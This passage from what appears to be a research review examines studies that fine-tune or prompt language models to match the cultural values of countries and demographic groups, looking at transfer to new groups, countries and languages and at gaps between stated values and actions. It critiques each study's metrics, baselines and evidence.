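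Adilazuarda and colleagues also combined the survey data with NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday behaviour with explanations of the relevant norms. In one story, a woman in Britain texts a friend before visiting and takes care not to overstay, and the task is to decide whether this is socially acceptable. Adding NormAd raised distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, but by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. The instruction-tuned Llama model's factual score rose to 50.4, above its level before any of this training.

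The benefit depended on the mix of training data. Llama's factual score fell to 19.6 when it was trained on stories alone, mostly because 72% of its replies were invalid. When the training data also included Wikipedia articles about each culture, Llama's distinctiveness fell back to 0.76. Adding scenarios to survey answers seems promising, but the evidence that it increases distinctiveness comes mostly from one model.

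### Training for the groups a model represents worst

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026) trains each model on the groups whose answers it gets most wrong, rather than on whole countries. The researchers created 63 personas, each defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They tested each persona on how important God is, rated from 1 to 10. For each model, they picked the five personas whose answers were furthest from human answers, then trained it on those groups' most common answers to other questions, excluding any about religion.

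Training the Polish model Bielik took 1,180 examples and under 15 minutes on one processor. The five personas it had matched worst were all American, and training reduced their distance from human answers by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the distance fell from 0.365 to 0.289, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

The same training made results worse for Chinese personas. The distance rose for 20 of the 23, by 50.2% on average across all 23, while Slovak personas improved by 10.4%. Before training, Bielik's five worst personas were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. The adapter seems to have raised ratings of God's importance for almost everyone. This moved the answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, and further from those of the mostly secular Chinese. Averaged over all the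 groups outside the training set, the change was not statistically significant, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the harm.

The same procedure failed for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. Its five worst personas were Chinese. Four of them got worse, and the average distance across the five rose by 13.9%. The researchers suggest that the model was too small or that its earlier training made it hard to change, but they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

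The study reports neither accuracy nor dispersion retention, so even Bielik's success is hard to compare with Ziaei's results. Before training, Bielik rated God's importance at 5 in 90% of its replies for the American men aged 30 to 49, while 37% of the real men chose 10. If a model gives everyone in a group the same answer, its distance shrinks as that answer nears the group's median, but its spread stays at zero. The improvement from 0.365 to 0.289 could therefore come largely from a shift towards higher ratings. Training on each group's most common answer also removes all disagreement within the group from the data, which makes a loss of spread more likely.

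## Whether the gains carry over to new groups, countries and languages

Claims that cultural training generalises rest on testing models on something absent from their training data. Depending on the study, this may be a combination of age and religion, a country, a language or a whole theory of values. Ziaei, for example, tested survey-trained models on new questions, while the largest study of demographic groups kept the questions the same and changed the people.

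### New combinations of familiar groups

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 WVS questions. They grouped these people by sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these traits, and kept every subgroup with at least 30 members. They trained on 50 subgroups, such as Buddhists, people aged 55 to 64 and Malay women, and tested on 48 others, each combining two traits that never appeared together in the training data. For example, a model that had seen the answers of Muslims and of people aged 55 to 64 had to answer as a Muslim aged 55 to 64. The correct answer was the subgroup's most common one.

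After one round of supervised fine-tuning, the average accuracy of seven small open models on the unseen subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 57.4%.

The models also answered the questions in their own words. A Mistral model compared each answer with one from GPT-4.1 and judged separately which was closer to the subgroup's stance and which was better overall. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model won, with ties counting as half, so 50% means it was level with GPT-4.1. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

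| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in value win rate (points) | Change in overall win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | 35.6% | 72.0% | +8.2 | +3.8 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 44.0% | 69.6% | +1.2 | −0.1* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 68.5% | +3.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2% | 66.1% | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B | 53.0% | 64.2% | +1.2 | +0.2* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 50.8% | 0.0* | +0.3* |
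| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 45.6% | −0.9 | −1.3 |

The value win rate rose by only 2.2 points on average. Five of the seven models improved significantly on values, but only three improved significantly overall, and Phi-4-mini got worse on both measures. After training, five models picked the right option more often than GPT-4.1, but all seven won fewer than half of the comparisons on values.

Tan and colleagues argue that the alignment is not superficial. They say that success on unseen subgroups means the models have learned to assemble a persona from its parts, and that the gains in free text suggest training changed how the models represent the persona's values.

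A simpler explanation for the results is that every test question was also in the training data, with answers from 50 subgroups of the same population. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the subgroups had the same most common answer, so a model could get these right by remembering one answer per question. Some of the unseen subgroups also contained nearly the same people as a training subgroup. The 236 Malays in the survey formed one training subgroup, and 227 of them made up the test subgroup of Malay Muslims. Similarly, 109 of the 111 Hindus made up the test subgroup of Indian Hindus.

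A natural check would be a rule that ignores the persona and always gives Singapore's overall most common answer. Tan and colleagues report no such baseline, but their data allow a rough estimate of how well a similar rule would do. For each question, they calculate

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{-\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m}{\log_2 \min(S, C)},$$

where $p_m$ is the share of subgroups whose most common answer is $m$, $S$ is the number of subgroups and $C$ is the number of answer options. A score of 0 means that all subgroups agree. The average over all questions is 0.187. By a standard result in information theory, the share of subgroups that depart from the leading answer can't exceed half the numerator. With ten options, the denominator is at most 3.32, so that share is at most $0.187 \times 3.32 / 2$, or 31% on average.

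A rule that gave every subgroup the leading answer would therefore be right at least 69% of the time, which is better than five of the seven trained models. The test subgroups may be more divided than average, which would lower this figure, but many of the questions have far fewer than ten options, which would raise it. Either way, a model could have achieved the reported gains without using the persona.

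Accuracy rose by 18.7 points on the 50 training subgroups and 17.4 on the 48 new ones, a small difference that fits this explanation. A model would show this pattern if it had learned to combine traits, but also if it had learned a single Singaporean answer to each question. Scoring only the 165 questions on which subgroups differ would help distinguish the two, as would giving the model the wrong persona, much as Cao and colleagues did with country names.

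The free-text test still resembles the survey, because its prompt lists the survey's answer options and asks which one the model would lean towards. In the one example that Tan and colleagues print in full, the persona is a Buddhist woman and the question is whether the government should be allowed to collect information about people without their knowledge. The most common answer among Buddhist women was that it definitely should not. GPT-4.1 and a Llama model both leaned towards "probably should", yet the judge rated both answers as matching the women's view reasonably well. This rating may be an unusual error, since the judge agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

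### Which groups gained most

Tan and colleagues also conclude that training widened the gap between subgroups. They measure the gap as the difference between the scores of the best-served and worst-served subgroups, divided by the larger score. The average gap in accuracy shrank from 0.240 to 0.179, but the gap in normalised error (the distance between an answer and the correct one, as a share of the scale) grew from 0.280 to 0.336.

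The second result depends on dividing by a number that training itself reduced. Here are the figures for subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models:

| Measure | Best subgroup | Worst subgroup | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 48.9% | 38.1% | 10.8 points | 22% |
| Accuracy after training | 67.7% | 55.2% | 12.5 points | 18% |
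| Error before training | 0.232 | 0.313 | 0.081 | 26% |
| Error after training | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.070 | 33% |

In absolute terms, the pattern reverses: the gap in accuracy grows and the gap in error shrinks. GPT-4.1 had no survey training but made errors about as large as the trained models' errors, and its relative gap in error was 0.368. A larger relative gap may therefore be normal for any model that makes small errors.

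Training still did little to help the subgroups that most needed it. Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, and had the smallest gain. After training, the models gave this subgroup's most common answer 55.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34. Results differed this much even though each subgroup had contributed the same number of training examples.

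### Countries outside the training data

A harder test leaves whole countries out. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, trained a Mistral model on Reddit forums where people put questions to Germans, Mexicans, Indians and people from 11 other countries. Rather than train a separate adapter for each country, they trained a small extra network, called a hypernetwork, which reads a written description of a culture and adjusts a shared adapter to suit it. The change to a layer's weights is

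$$\Delta W = A\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,B,$$

where all cultures share the matrices $A$ and $B$, and $z$ is a short list of numbers that the hypernetwork produces from the description. Because it needs only a description, the method can be applied to a country that was not in the training data.

The test was CulturalBench, a set of human-written and human-checked questions about local cultures. The model picks one of four answers in the easy version and judges each of the four as true or false in the hard version. The table shows accuracy as easy / hard.

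| Method | Countries in training | Countries not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.6% / 35.0% | 53.9% / 30.5% |
| Untrained model given a description of the culture | 64.1% / 34.1% | 62.9% / 31.5% |
| One ordinary adapter for all countries | 66.2% / 28.3% | 64.9% / 29.1% |
| Zhyper | 70.2% / 40.4% | 67.8% / 36.3% |

Compared with putting a description in the prompt, Zhyper gained about six points on familiar countries and five on new ones. Around three quarters of this gain carried over to the new countries in both the easy and the hard version.

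This is good evidence of transfer, but mostly transfer of knowledge rather than values. The countries were also new only to this stage of training. Mistral's pretraining data presumably covered all of them, and the adapter may have made that knowledge easier to use.

In a second version, Abdalla and colleagues trained on five world regions and left out two. In North America, Zhyper scored 71.8% on the easy questions, compared with 66.9% for the description alone. But English-language models probably know North America best, so it is a weak test of unfamiliar cultures. In Oceania, Zhyper scored 69.2%, while the ordinary shared adapter scored 76.9%. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that Oceania differs too much from the training regions. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the published percentages fit a test of only 26 Oceanian questions, in which the two methods would differ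 by two answers.

### One model for nine countries

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one country's data helps with another's, without leaving any country out. It compares nine models, each trained on one country's data, with a single model trained on data from all nine countries, which include Argentina and the United States.

They used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on survey results. They turned each country's most common answers to 62 WVS questions into statements of its norms, and sorted these into eight topics, such as religion and work. During training, a small Qwen model answered questions in its own words, and GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the country's norms on that topic. Answers scored 1 if they supported a norm, -1 if they contradicted one, and 0 if they were evasive or unrelated. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 81% of 101 sampled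 answers.

For every country except Iraq, the joint model was closer to the national WVS results than the country's separate model. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, average similarity was 72.5 before training, 79.5 with separate models and 82.8 with the joint one. The United States gained most from joint training, scoring 76.7 with its own model and 84.7 with the joint one. Joint training also raised the average for ordinary SFT from 75.9 to 79.5, with improvements for all nine countries.

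The model is unlikely to have learned what Americans believe from Iraqi and Bangladeshi norms. The joint model was trained on nine times as many questions, so it may simply have become better at answering surveys. Training on nine sets of partly conflicting norms may also have made its answers less extreme, which would bring them closer to almost any country's distribution of answers.

Results on Hofstede's questionnaire, which was not used to build the rewards, support this more cautious reading. Reinforcement learning roughly halved the average distance from the published national scores, from 246 to 120 with separate models and 118 with the joint one. That is a substantial gain on a different instrument, but sharing data across countries added almost nothing to it. The remaining distance is large, equivalent to an error of about 48 points out of 100 on each of the six dimensions. Progress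 on one set of values may be a poor guide to progress on others, as Khan and colleagues found when they tried to extrapolate between Hofstede's dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues believe that their method makes a model internalise norms that SFT only teaches it to imitate. In one example, both Iraqi models chose the usual Iraqi answers to related survey questions. A user then asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained with rewards answered yes and cited Iraqi family values, while the SFT model listed considerations on both sides. But the reward penalised evasive answers relative to supportive ones, so it had trained the first model to take a clear position.

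### A new theory of values, with no country named

The most demanding country-level test in this group, from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), changes the questions, their format and the theory behind them at once. The researchers started with survey answers from 100 people per country. Language models turned these into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that didn't. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it. The researchers then used DPO to train separate Llama 3.1 models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, each on about 18,000 pairs of replies.

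The test used GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores cultures on nine dimensions. Each model advised on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally, and GPT-5 Mini rated the replies from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The prompt named no country, so the test measured a change in default answers, unlike most of the studies covered so far.

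Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India), and all five improvements were significant. Telling the untrained model that the user was from a given country reduced the error by at most 6.3%, and none of those changes was significant. With 5,000 training pairs for India, data based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data based on invented Indian personas.

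After training, the models' ratings were still far from those of the countries they were meant to represent. The error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943 points on the seven-point scale, but the five countries differ from one another by only 0.494 on average. Some of the remaining error may come from comparing a model's ratings of advice with managers' survey answers, because models and managers may use the scale differently.

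The five trained models differed from one another by 0.089 on average, only 18% of the difference between the countries themselves. This limits how much of the gain can be specific to a country. If another country's model is 0.089 away from the Indian one, its error for India can be at most $0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032$. Even that would be 21% below the untrained model's error, so training on, say, Japanese or Zimbabwean answers would have produced about three quarters of India's improvement. The exact share depends on how far the Indian model is from the others, but all five countries' data appear to have produced mostly the same shift.

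When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Qwen models, they tested only Brazil. They chose it partly because a rival dataset covered only Brazil and India among their five countries, and partly because Brazil is further than India from the global average, which makes it the stricter test. By the same reasoning, India's 27.7% reduction in error is the least persuasive of the main results, even though it is the largest. The error for Brazil fell by 6.7% with the smaller Qwen model and 6.0% with the larger one, much less than for any country with Llama. The team had not tuned the training settings for Qwen, which may explain part of the difference.

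People in three of the countries also compared the trained models' advice with the untrained model's and chose which reply was more typical of their country. Indians chose the trained model's reply with probability 0.72, Japanese people with probability 0.71, and Brazilians with probability 0.58, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. These comparisons used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so they show that people can recognise the change where it is large, but don't measure how often people would notice it in ordinary use.

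SFT kept 23% of the difference between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two, more than DPO did. This agrees with the earlier evidence that DPO is more likely to remove variety. It also suggests that the dilemmas contain more information about national differences than the DPO models learned.

### From English to other languages

Developers have more training data in English than in most other languages, so it would help if cultural training in English also changed a model's answers in German or Japanese. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* with CLCA, a method that uses no survey answers in training.

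A large Llama model wrote both characters' lines in short scenes set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. In one, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall helps a tourist find a toilet. A model also labelled the intention behind each remark and any cultural expectation it reflected, such as courtesy towards an older person. GPT-4 filtered out poor examples, leaving 509 conversations. Smaller models learned to continue the conversations and explain the intentions.

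For the test, the models answered 44 WVS questions on social values as 1,000 personas per country. In English, Llama 3.1 8B matched the real respondent's answer 39.7% of the time after training, up from 31.6%. Gains for most other models were smaller, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 44.1% to 43.4%.

Liu and colleagues then translated the questions and prompts into the main language of each country except the United Kingdom. All six multilingual models moved closer to the human answers on average across these languages, although their training had been entirely in English. The Llama models gained more than the Qwen models. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which had not improved in English, gained 1.4 points in accuracy.

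Control experiments suggest that the gain did not come from further training alone. Llama's accuracy in English stayed between 31.5% and 32.9% when the conversations were about mathematics or facts about the country's culture. Learning only the intentions left accuracy at 31.2%, and learning only the conversations raised it to 34.5%, so the full gain required both.

These results separate the effect of language from that of survey format better than most, because neither the questions nor the test languages appeared in the training examples. However, the countries were the same as in the training scenes, and the prompts still gave the model a persona from the country, so the gain was in answering as someone from that country when asked to. The test also used GPT-4's translations instead of the questionnaires that respondents had used. Wording can differ between versions, as it did for the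 question on casual sex, so German or Japanese respondents may have answered a slightly different question from the one the model was given.

Part of the improvement could also come from fewer refusals, since the study counts refusals as wrong answers. Training a model to stay in character might well make it more likely to answer personal questions in any language.

### Whether general training serves everyone equally

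All these experiments start from models that developers had already trained to be helpful and safe. That training affects countries unevenly before any cultural training begins. In Ziaei's tests, for example, it removed much more disagreement from Tulu 3's answers for non-WEIRD countries than for WEIRD ones.

The Singaporean study also found differences between groups. Before survey training, the seven open models gave the most common Protestant answer 50.7% of the time and the most common Buddhist answer 43.4%. Accuracy was higher for people aged 16 to 24 (47.5%) than for those aged 35 to 44 (43.3%). The Ghent researchers likewise found that models agreed most with Protestants in Europe.

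Tan and colleagues add that models favour men and Chinese Singaporeans, but the evidence for this is weaker. The models were only 0.3 points more accurate for men than for women. By ethnic group overall, they were slightly more accurate for Indians (44.6%) than for Chinese people (44.1%), and least accurate for Malays (41.1%).

Knowledge of local customs varies by region in a less predictable way. The untrained Mistral model in the Zhyper study answered 69.4% of the easy questions about Africa correctly, compared with 67.1% for North America, 47.5% for Latin America and 45.7% for the Middle East. The questions about some regions may be harder. Zhyper raised accuracy to 62.1% for the Middle East and 62.6% for Latin America, but accuracy for Africa also rose, to 78.1%.

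Safety training may also limit how closely a model can match a country's values. In the GLOBE test, the five country models improved on most dimensions but hardly changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries more closely would require replies that current models have learned to avoid, such as defending unequal rights to work. They leave open whether such replies would represent a culture faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias. The models also got worse on humane orientation, which is harder to explain by safety training.

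Survey training can make a model less likely to refuse sensitive questions. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B refused 4.9% of the questions it was asked when simulating the unseen Singaporean subgroups. For all 98 subgroups, it refused to say how justifiable homosexuality is, or whether a man may beat his wife. After training, it refused none of the questions. This is an improvement for simulating survey respondents, and it probably explains part of Llama's 6.6-point gain in accuracy. A developer who plans to use the same model as an assistant would need to check whether it had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

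## Whether stated values show up in advice, decisions and conversation

Most of the tests described so far collect survey answers or, as in the Singaporean study, free-text replies to survey questions. People also ask assistants for things like advice on a job offer or a judgment on whether a comment is offensive. The value–action gap is the difference between the values a model states and the choices it makes in concrete situations. In Khan and colleagues' study, the ratings of cover letters changed with the instructions, which suggests that such choices can be hard to predict.

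A model can recognise the right behaviour without producing it. *The Culture Within* (2026) measures how much better three open models match documented behaviour in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. The gap was 7.9 percentage points for Llama, −1.4 for Gemma and 11.2 for Qwen when the models chose from a list, but 21.8, 26.3 and 23.6 points when they wrote freely. Stating the relevant value in the prompt still left gaps of 20.0 to 21.8 points, while adding the country as well reduced them to between 5.8 and 7.3. These models seem to connect behaviour with a country's name more than with the value behind it.

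### How a value–action test works

In a value–action test, a researcher asks a model how far it agrees with a value, gives it a situation in which that value favours one option, and checks whether its choice fits its stated view. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) did this for 56 values from Schwartz's theory, 12 countries and 11 topics such as work, health and religion. They used a language model to write two actions for every combination, one for someone who holds the value and one for someone who rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

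One item concerns "social power" at work in India. The researchers asked the model how far it agreed with this value in that setting and averaged its answers to eight versions of the question. The model disagreed. In a separate prompt, also in eight versions, they asked it to choose between two actions, with the order shuffled. It chose the one that begins "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively" and goes on to describe enforcing deadlines, so the item counts as a mismatch.

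But the chosen action is ordinary project management, and someone could dislike dominating others and still run a team this way. Raters with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions correct, so some of the measured gap probably comes from the items themselves.

The scoring also makes the gap look larger than many readers would expect. Shen and colleagues use the F1 score, which here amounts to

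$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{2D + M},$$

where $D$ is the number of cases in which the model rejects a value in both its statement and its action, and $M$ is the number of mismatches. Cases in which it accepts the value both times don't count. Suppose a model accepts the value both times in 75 of 100 cases, rejects it both times in 10, and contradicts itself in 15. Its statements and actions match 85% of the time, but its F1 score is only 0.57.

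GPT-4o-mini had the best average F1 score, 0.56, but its chosen action still contradicted its stated value in 15.5% of 7,392 cases. Across the seven models tested, the mismatch rate ranged from 14.3% for GPT-4o to 19.2% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of just 0.18, but 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches went in the same direction, with the model rejecting a value and then choosing the action that expressed it. It may simply have chosen whichever action sounded more constructive.

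Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.65 for the United Kingdom, compared with 0.49 for India and 0.47 for the Philippines. Llama 3.3 scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. Gemma 2 was an exception, scoring 0.46 for the United States, India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Uganda. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more contradictions. If the model in the example rejected the value both times in five cases instead of ten, its F1 score would drop to 0.40 with the same 15 mismatches.

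The test also uses no survey answers or decisions from people in these countries, so a model could get a perfect score for being consistent and still have values that differ from theirs.

### How large the gap is in people

People don't always act on their stated values either, so a gap between a model's stated values and its choices means little without a human comparison. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models and 47 Americans fill in a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values, then choose what to do in the same dilemmas, taken from Reddit posts.

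In one dilemma, a separated mother learns that the father of her three-year-old son is taking the boy to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Each option is meant to express a different value. The value labels are hidden, but the first option probably stands for power and the last for tradition.

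Huang and colleagues scored each value twice, once from a questionnaire and once from how often participants chose the matching action. Across the ten values, the two scores had a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Stated values therefore predicted choices poorly in both groups. Yao and colleagues had similarly found that a Schwartz questionnaire predicted people's priorities in concrete situations barely better than chance.

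The difference between 0.41 and 0.32 is too small to show that models are less consistent than people. With only ten values to correlate, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8.

The dilemmas themselves may also weaken the correlation. The average human choices matched the models' almost perfectly (0.99), which suggests that some options are better advice whatever a person values. For example, most people would probably think it sensible to propose a meeting about the bouncy castle.

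The models also agreed with one another far more than people did. In the dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, even when one was American and the other Chinese, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. As in the survey studies, a model's country of origin made almost no difference. It is unclear whether it should have, because all the human participants were born in the United States and nobody asked Chinese people about the same dilemmas.

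A second experiment, relevant to country prompting, asked four of the models which action best reflected a given value. They were right 88.7% of the time on average. Their accuracy fell slightly when they were told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, by up to 6.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the models can answer as a kind of person almost as well as they can identify what that person would do.

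Given these results, a value–action gap is evidence of superficial conformity only if it is larger than the gap among the people whose values the model is supposed to share, measured on the same items. Suppose 30% of Indonesians who say that children should obey their parents would still tell the 26-year-old with the job offer to take it. A model that endorses obedience and gives her this advice 30% of the time is as consistent as they are, while one that never gives it has no gap but oversimplifies Indonesian opinion. The model also has to make exceptions in the same situations as Indonesians do. If it made them equally often, but for marriage instead of work, its advice would still differ from theirs.

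The size of the gap also depends on how closely the situation follows the survey question. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turned ten WVS measures into 600 dilemmas, each written to force a choice along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Direct survey answers predicted the choices for most of the ten measures. Decisions in Reddit posts are messier because several values can apply at once.

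### Narrowing the gap with a small human sample

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, object that Shen and colleagues had no human benchmark, and supply one for a different task. It comes from an earlier experiment in which 929 American adults played a robber choosing between two beaches. A queen announced, possibly falsely, where she had put new security. Players estimated the probability that each beach was protected, then robbed one or gave up. Wang and colleagues count a gap between belief and action when players robbed the beach they had rated more likely to be protected.

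People did this 24.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 did it almost every time when given each player's demographic details. Fine-tuning it on about 30 people's answers cut the rate by more than half. Fine-tuning it on a quarter of the players from all eight versions of the experiment lowered the rate to 23.8% or 24.4%, depending on how the researchers picked the players.

The task isn't cultural, and it compares actions with beliefs about security rather than with values. Robbing a protected beach can also be consistent with those beliefs, because a robbery there still succeeds 30% of the time and the treasure may be worth the risk. But the untrained model's rate was so far above the human rate that the comparison clearly revealed a fault, and training on a small amount of data removed most of it.

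Matching the human rate did not mean that the models had learned why people behave as they do. Statistical analysis of the human data had found 13 significant effects, such as links between what players believed and what they did. The best fine-tuned model reproduced ten of these and added three that were absent from the human data. Similarly, a model trained on local people's values and decisions could become about as inconsistent as those people are, but for different reasons.

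### Advice on behalf of 36 countries

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to test advice across many cultures. They wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions, most with help from GPT-3.5, and gave them to five models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. In one dilemma, the user can take a medicine that protects their immunocompromised family but makes the user ill every day. Taking it is the collectivist choice, and refusing it is the individualist one. The models had to choose one option, either while imagining that they were "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries or in reply to a prompt in that country's language.

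Kharchenko and colleagues then correlated the models' choices with the countries' published scores. When the prompt named the country, the correlations for individualism were positive but modest, from 0.18 for Llama 3 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and Command R+. For long-term orientation they were close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.08, and more than 80% of the answers favoured the long-term option, even for countries that score low on it. Prompts in the local language gave less consistent results, with a correlation for individualism of 0.48 for GPT-4 but −0.13 for Command R+.

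They conclude that models can tell cultural values apart but don't consistently uphold them in advice. The second claim is better supported than the first. Their evidence for the first is how accurately each model's answers sort countries into high and low scorers. GPT-4 reached 83% on power distance when the prompt named the country, yet its advice on that dimension correlated at −0.49 with the countries' scores. The reported accuracies are each model's highest, and a method that puts nearly every country in the same group can score well if most countries belong in that group.

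The choice of target is also questionable, because a national score is not a measure of what people there would advise in a particular case. In one dilemma, children have been fighting over toys for days, and the model must advise whether they should compete for them or negotiate. Italy scores high on masculinity, which Hofstede associates with competition, so by this standard an Italian should tell them to compete. Llama 3, answering as an Italian, told them to negotiate, which is probably what most Italian parents would advise.

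*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) updates this approach with ten dilemmas on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, and separates the effect of the prompt's language from that of the named country. It presents scenarios as a way to eliminate social desirability bias, but they probably only reduce it, since a model can also give advice because it sounds admirable.

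### From survey answers to practical tasks

Advice is hard to score, so other researchers use tasks with agreed answers. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether survey training helps models recognise content such as hate speech, gender bias and spam in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. They also used true-or-false questions about customs in China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey.

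The paper that introduces CultureManager compares the method with survey training. For each culture, GPT-4o writes web searches, summarises the results and turns them into about 1,000 labelled examples in the format of that culture's tasks. Each culture has its own adapter, and the model predicts which culture a new text comes from and switches on the matching adapter.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the five cultures or countries. The content tasks used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the customs questions used a Qwen model with 7 billion.

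| Method | Recognising content | Customs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Untrained model with a cultural prompt | 48.7 | 31.6 |
| Survey answers, one culture per model | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Survey answers, five cultures in one model | 39.9 | 49.8 |
| Reworded survey answers (CultureLLM), one culture per model | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| Reworded survey answers (CultureLLM), five cultures in one model | 50.2 | 54.0 |
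| Examples from the task itself | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Some of the benefit of survey training carried over to these tasks, but on the content tasks a prompt worked better than training a separate model on each culture's survey answers, even when reworded versions of those answers were added. CultureManager did best on both kinds of test, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that broad value data needs to be adapted to the task. But models trained on examples from the task itself scored lower than models trained on reworded survey answers. Data in the right format is therefore not enough, and the amount or variety of data may matter as much.

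The results with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, are less encouraging for survey training. On the Arabic tasks, the larger model scored 65.1 without survey training and 63.3 or 62.8 with it, depending on the kind of training. On the Bengali tasks, its score rose from 33.0 to 37.2 or 41.5. Survey training may help little where a model already performs well.

Combining several cultures in one model had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues see evidence of interference, and the Turkish score on the content tasks fell from 52.6 to 44.5 with plain survey answers. With reworded answers, however, the shared model did better on Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and worse on Spanish and Turkish, for a small overall gain. *CultureRL*, described earlier, also found that one model for nine countries did better than separate ones.

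When the researchers trained one model on CultureManager's data for all five cultures, interference lowered performance more than it had with survey answers. They attribute this to the variety of task formats. Since each culture had different tasks, the model may have been confusing tasks rather than cultures.

These tasks also test values only loosely. One of CultureManager's largest gains was on Chinese spam detection, where its score rose from 43.3 to 63.5, but recognising spam has little to do with what Chinese people believe.

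### Assigned values in conversation

A value can also disappear during a conversation, especially when the other speaker disagrees. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested this with 1,238 personas based on real WVS respondents. The prompt gave each persona a biography, a position on both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map and a randomly chosen way of arguing. Personas from different cultures then debated subjects such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Each persona took part in an average of about six conversations of about ten turns, and received summaries of its earlier ones.

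Gemini 3 Flash judged which values each persona had expressed in the conversations. The strict measure required a persona to lean clearly towards its assigned side, while the lenient measure also accepted a balanced position.

| Model | Showed assigned values in first two conversations (strict) | Same, lenient | Drifted later (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
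| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

The models therefore failed mostly at the start, and personas rarely changed their values once they had expressed them. Personas told to be persuasive had about three to five times the comparison group's odds of expressing the wrong values. Atif and colleagues suggest that this instruction makes a model look for the argument most likely to win, whatever the persona believes.

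The low drift is weaker evidence of durable values than it appears. The prompt repeated the persona's values throughout and included the statement that "values are deeply ingrained", which is close to an instruction not to change. The drift measure also compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which included those two.

The failure at the start may also be overstated. A devout farmer arguing about water limits has little reason to mention God, so a reader of that debate might not guess how traditional he is. Like the first value–action tests, the study lacks a human baseline, which would require real WVS respondents to debate the same subjects. The judge's accuracy is uncertain, too. Its agreement with two human raters was only moderate (0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and was much higher with one than with the other.

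The errors shifted personas toward traditional and survival values and away from the middle. In the assigned profiles, 10.3% of personas combined traditional and survival values. By the end of the conversations, the judge put 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas in that group, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's. Personas with a middle position on both axes fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. The topics may explain some of this, because debates about pensions and crop prices invite arguments about economic security. Still, anyone who used these conversations to study public opinion would find fewer moderates than the survey did.

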